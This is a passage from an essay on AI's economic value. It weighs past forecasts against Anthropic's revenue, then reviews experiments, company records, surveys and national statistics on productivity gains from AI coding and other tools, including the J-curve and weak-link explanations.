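He was right that investment would rise sharply. He thought AI research was getting $10 billion a year in 2021. Anthropic alone has now committed about $900 billion, in contracts that run for nearly two decades.

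Yudkowsky's forecast for Codex was much too low if it applies to coding tools in general. Income of $10 million in 2022, doubling every year, would have reached $160 million in 2026. If only 25% of Anthropic's revenue came from coding, the company would have earned about $4.2 billion from it in the third quarter alone. Yudkowsky had allowed for a massive leap, but he doesn't get much credit for that because he had also allowed for five years of stagnation.

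Yudkowsky's example of the 99 per cent car has been a poor guide to software, where customers paid for tools that were wrong most of the time. His wider view is consistent with these sales, because he allowed for a hundred-billion-dollar AI business without AGI. Sales so far also seem to support Cotra's suggestion that lightly regulated work such as software could bring huge gains.

These figures don't show whether most of AI's value will come once AGI exists. Anthropic puts the value of the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion a year. If AGI could do all of it and sellers charged a tenth of that value, they would take in $4 trillion a year. The two companies' current run rate is less than 4 per cent of that.

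The timing is just as uncertain. Anthropic first earned more than $10 billion in a quarter in spring 2026. If AGI arrives in 2028, large revenue will have come only about two years before it, which would be close to what Yudkowsky expected. If it arrives in 2045, the gap will be nearly twenty years, which would fit Christiano's view much better. Anthropic warned investors in November that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The slower third quarter is only weak evidence against that, because a single quarter's sales would look much the same either way.

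## What buyers of today's AI gain

Customers paid Anthropic more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, presumably because they expected to gain from it, but they may not have gained. Many of Boulton and Watt's customers lost money while the engine makers profited. Measuring a buyer's gain requires estimating what would have happened without AI. The estimated gains are mostly largest in studies of one person's output and smallest in studies of profits or national output.

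### Experiments

The most reliable way to measure what users gain from AI is to decide at random whether they may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this for METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on large public software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task.

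Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 per cent.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. These programmers also knew their code extremely well, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. The result is weak evidence about beginners or new projects, and the tools have since improved a lot. It is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

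METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial and 4 per cent less for the new recruits. Both margins of error include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, because programmers who expected the most from AI often chose not to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take two hours either way, and two that take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial finds no benefit, although AI would have cut the time for all ten from 56 hours to 20. METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but it can't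 say how much more.

METR offered programmers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and some declined because they would have had to do half the tasks without AI. That suggests they valued the tools, though perhaps only because the tools made the work more pleasant. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off.

Trials in other kinds of work mostly find gains, especially for weaker workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which customer service staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba got AI-suggested diagnoses and solutions, which they could use, change or ignore. They responded faster, and the weaker staff improved most. But the best staff solved fewer problems and got worse ratings, so a company that gives everyone the same tool may lose some of the benefit.

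In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without AI. AI helped people at every level of education and helped the less educated most. This is useful evidence about one task, but it can't show whether an employer would have earned more from the better answers.

### Company records

A company's records can cover years of ordinary work, but the people in them usually choose when to start using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to check, and merging adds them to the product.

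The records cover 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active programmer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged requests and includes engineers who submitted nothing, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

AI probably didn't cause all of the increase in programmers' output. The researchers compared each programmer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for anything affecting the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who hadn't started yet, give gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither of them statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods underestimate a gain that grows with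 use.

Programmers submitted about 12 per cent more work when they started using AI, and about twice as much after nine months. The models were improving over the same period, so the records can't show how much of the later gain came from practice.

The company spent an average of $856 per programmer on Claude Code in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. If AI accounts for 14 of the 44 monthly requests, as the main estimate implies, each extra request cost about $60 in fees. If a programmer costs the company $15,000 a month, 21 requests a month without AI would cost about $700 each. The extra requests would be worth buying even if they were only a fifth as valuable as those made without AI, provided that checking them took little time.

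Reviewing code was the main difficulty. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. Automated review took over much of the work, and the share of requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo didn't rise, but some faults take longer to appear.

He and colleagues consider this company an unusually favourable case, because it set no limit on spending and had a lot of new code. AI raised output by about 44 per cent in newer projects and by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones.

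Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what happens after programmers write more code, using more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each new AI user with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier, because a programmer from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

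| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the download site SourceForge. More new apps appeared, particularly on the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four sites.

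The GitHub figures come from public projects, so they miss most of the software that businesses write for themselves. The comparison also follows programmers for only about 30 weeks after they adopt a tool, so a product that takes a year to finish would add a lot of code but no releases in that time.

### Surveys

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because a researcher might use AI to build in an hour a chart that would have taken a week, but would never have spent a week on it. The median worker claimed to be three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question.

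Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the work of only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covers whole businesses. It reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But only 37 per cent of all respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The figure in the previous survey was 39 per cent, according to the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard.

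These figures describe different groups, so they don't show that nearly every company using agents makes money from them. Agent use at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Gains could also have grown while the share of companies reporting one stayed at 37 per cent, because a company whose gain rose from $1 million to $10 million would count once in each year. But the share reporting gains of at least 5 per cent of operating profit was also flat, at about 6 per cent.

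The sample, which IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives as 1,719 people in 97 countries, was large but not random. Eighty per cent said AI had improved their own productivity. People can judge that more easily than AI's effect on a large company's profit, though the METR trial shows how wrong they can still be.

The US Census Bureau surveys a much more representative sample of businesses, but it mainly asks whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and the share saying yes rose from about 4 per cent in 2023 to about 10 per cent in 2025. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to roughly 18 per cent. That jump reflects the broader question rather than a sudden rise in adoption. A shop that used AI only to write adverts, for example, might have answered no to the old question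 and yes to the new one.

### National statistics and the productivity J-curve

Output per hour in American business grew about 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and somewhat more than 2 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. AI may have contributed, but productivity growth has often changed by that much for other reasons.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated AI's contribution to productivity by surveying American workers in late 2024. Users said AI saved them 5.4 per cent of their working hours, or 1.4 per cent of all workers' hours when non-users are included. The economists calculated that these time savings could raise national productivity by about 1.1 per cent. Their estimate relies on workers' own reports and predates most use of AI agents.

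A real gain in software could easily be invisible in national figures. Jones and Tonetti estimate that software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If the value of all software output rose by 30 per cent over three years, national output would grow by an extra 0.2 percentage points a year. Statisticians often revise their growth figures by more than that.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that early gains may also fail to show up because a major new technology requires a lot of investment that statisticians don't count, such as training staff and redesigning jobs.

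Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make £10 million of goods a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to reorganise the business around AI.

1. In the first year, the other 90 workers make £9 million of goods. Statisticians see output per worker fall by 10 per cent, because they don't count the reorganisation as something the firm has produced. If it is worth the £1 million of lost goods, total output hasn't really fallen.
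2. In the second year, the ten workers return and the firm makes £10.5 million of goods. Measured output per worker is now 5 per cent above its original level.
3. Part of that increase is a return on the earlier investment. If the reorganisation has to earn £250,000 a year to pay for itself, only the other £250,000, or 2.5 per cent, is a true productivity gain.

Measured productivity therefore dips below actual productivity and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity in 2017 would be about 16 per cent above the official level if hidden investment linked to computers and software were counted.

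But hidden investment reduces measured growth only while it is rising as a share of output. If firms spend the same share on reorganising every year, statisticians miss the same share every year and measured growth is unaffected. To hide one percentage point of American growth, uncounted investment would have to rise by about $300 billion in a year, and by at least as much again the next year to keep hiding it. Spending on data centres would not contribute to this rise, because statisticians already count it as investment. An increase of $300 billion is possible, since reorganising a business can cost more than the software, but it is about twice the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

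The J-curve can be used to excuse almost any disappointing figure, because its defenders can say that the dip isn't over yet. Three findings would count against it:

- Firms' records show that staff spend little extra time on training and reorganisation.
- Firms that did reorganise early fail to pull ahead of similar firms within a few years.
- Hidden investment levels off and national productivity still doesn't rise above its old trend.

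Using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that industrial AI had a J-shaped effect in American manufacturing. It reduced productivity and profitability at first, especially in older businesses, but brought gains in the longer term. The factories also held more half-finished goods, so some of the early loss was probably real disruption rather than a measurement error. But the study covered factory AI from before ChatGPT, and a chatbot subscription is much less disruptive. The programmers in He and colleagues' study had no initial dip in pull requests.

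### Why the gains shrink on the way to profits

Weak links best explain why 2.5 times as many pull requests produced only 1.3 times as many releases. People still had to review the code, decide what to include and prepare a product for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. At 0.25, if AI's output and human effort each account for half of a stage of production, unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26 per cent.

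The rise in lines of code is weaker evidence, because AI can write ten lines where a person would write two. A weak link may also be temporary. The company that He and colleagues studied ran short of reviewers, then automated much of the reviewing within months.

An experiment on 515 startups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, supports the view that firms gain less from AI when they are slow to reorganise around it. All the startups received training and access to leading AI models, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Some, chosen at random, also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the rest, these startups found 44 per cent more uses for AI, were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue.

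Both groups had the same tools, so this is good evidence that firms can gain a lot by learning where to use them. The result may not carry over to a bank with 50,000 employees, and a few very successful startups can greatly raise average revenue. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the organisations with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned how they worked, compared with a quarter of the rest. That is weaker evidence, since successful companies may have more money to spend on redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on it.

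Competition can keep profits flat even when AI makes a business more productive. Suppose every law firm in a city uses AI to cut the cost of drafting a contract from £1,000 to £800, and competition brings the price down from £1,100 to £900. Each firm still makes £100 per contract and would truthfully tell McKinsey that AI hadn't raised its profits. But every client saves £200, which would be a large gain to society, similar to those Nordhaus found.

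There is little evidence that this is already happening. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it with AI, which saves the buyer money but means a software company loses a sale. Lower prices can't explain the gap between pull requests and releases, though, because that gap appears before customers are involved. There is also no evidence from the app stores that customers are using more software, although some may have found an app that suited them better.

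Some of the extra work may also be worth very little. METR's distinction between speed and value suggests this, as does the rising share of new apps that almost nobody uses.

How much of AI's value is still to come depends on which of these explanations is right. If firms are slow to reorganise, today's AI could become much more valuable to them even if it never improved. If weak links are the problem, most of the remaining gain depends on AI that can do the tasks today's AI can't. If customers are getting the benefit, a good part of the value has already arrived, but the surveys miss it because they don't measure customers' gains.

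Better records could separate them:

| Explanation | What to measure | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak links | Waiting time at each stage of the work | Work piles up before the human stages, and adding people there raises output sharply |
| Slow reorganisation | Output at firms that keep the same AI model for a year | Gains keep growing although the model hasn't changed |
| Gains passed to customers | Prices, quality and profits by industry | Prices fall or quality improves most where firms use AI most, while profits stay flat |
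| Low-value extra work | Sales and use of each product | Extra products find few users, even after several years |

The most useful study would be an experiment on ordinary firms. Researchers could give one group AI tools alone, another the tools and help with reorganising, and a third the tools and extra reviewers. They would need to track the firms' prices and profits for at least two or three years, and the firms would probably want newer models before the study ended.
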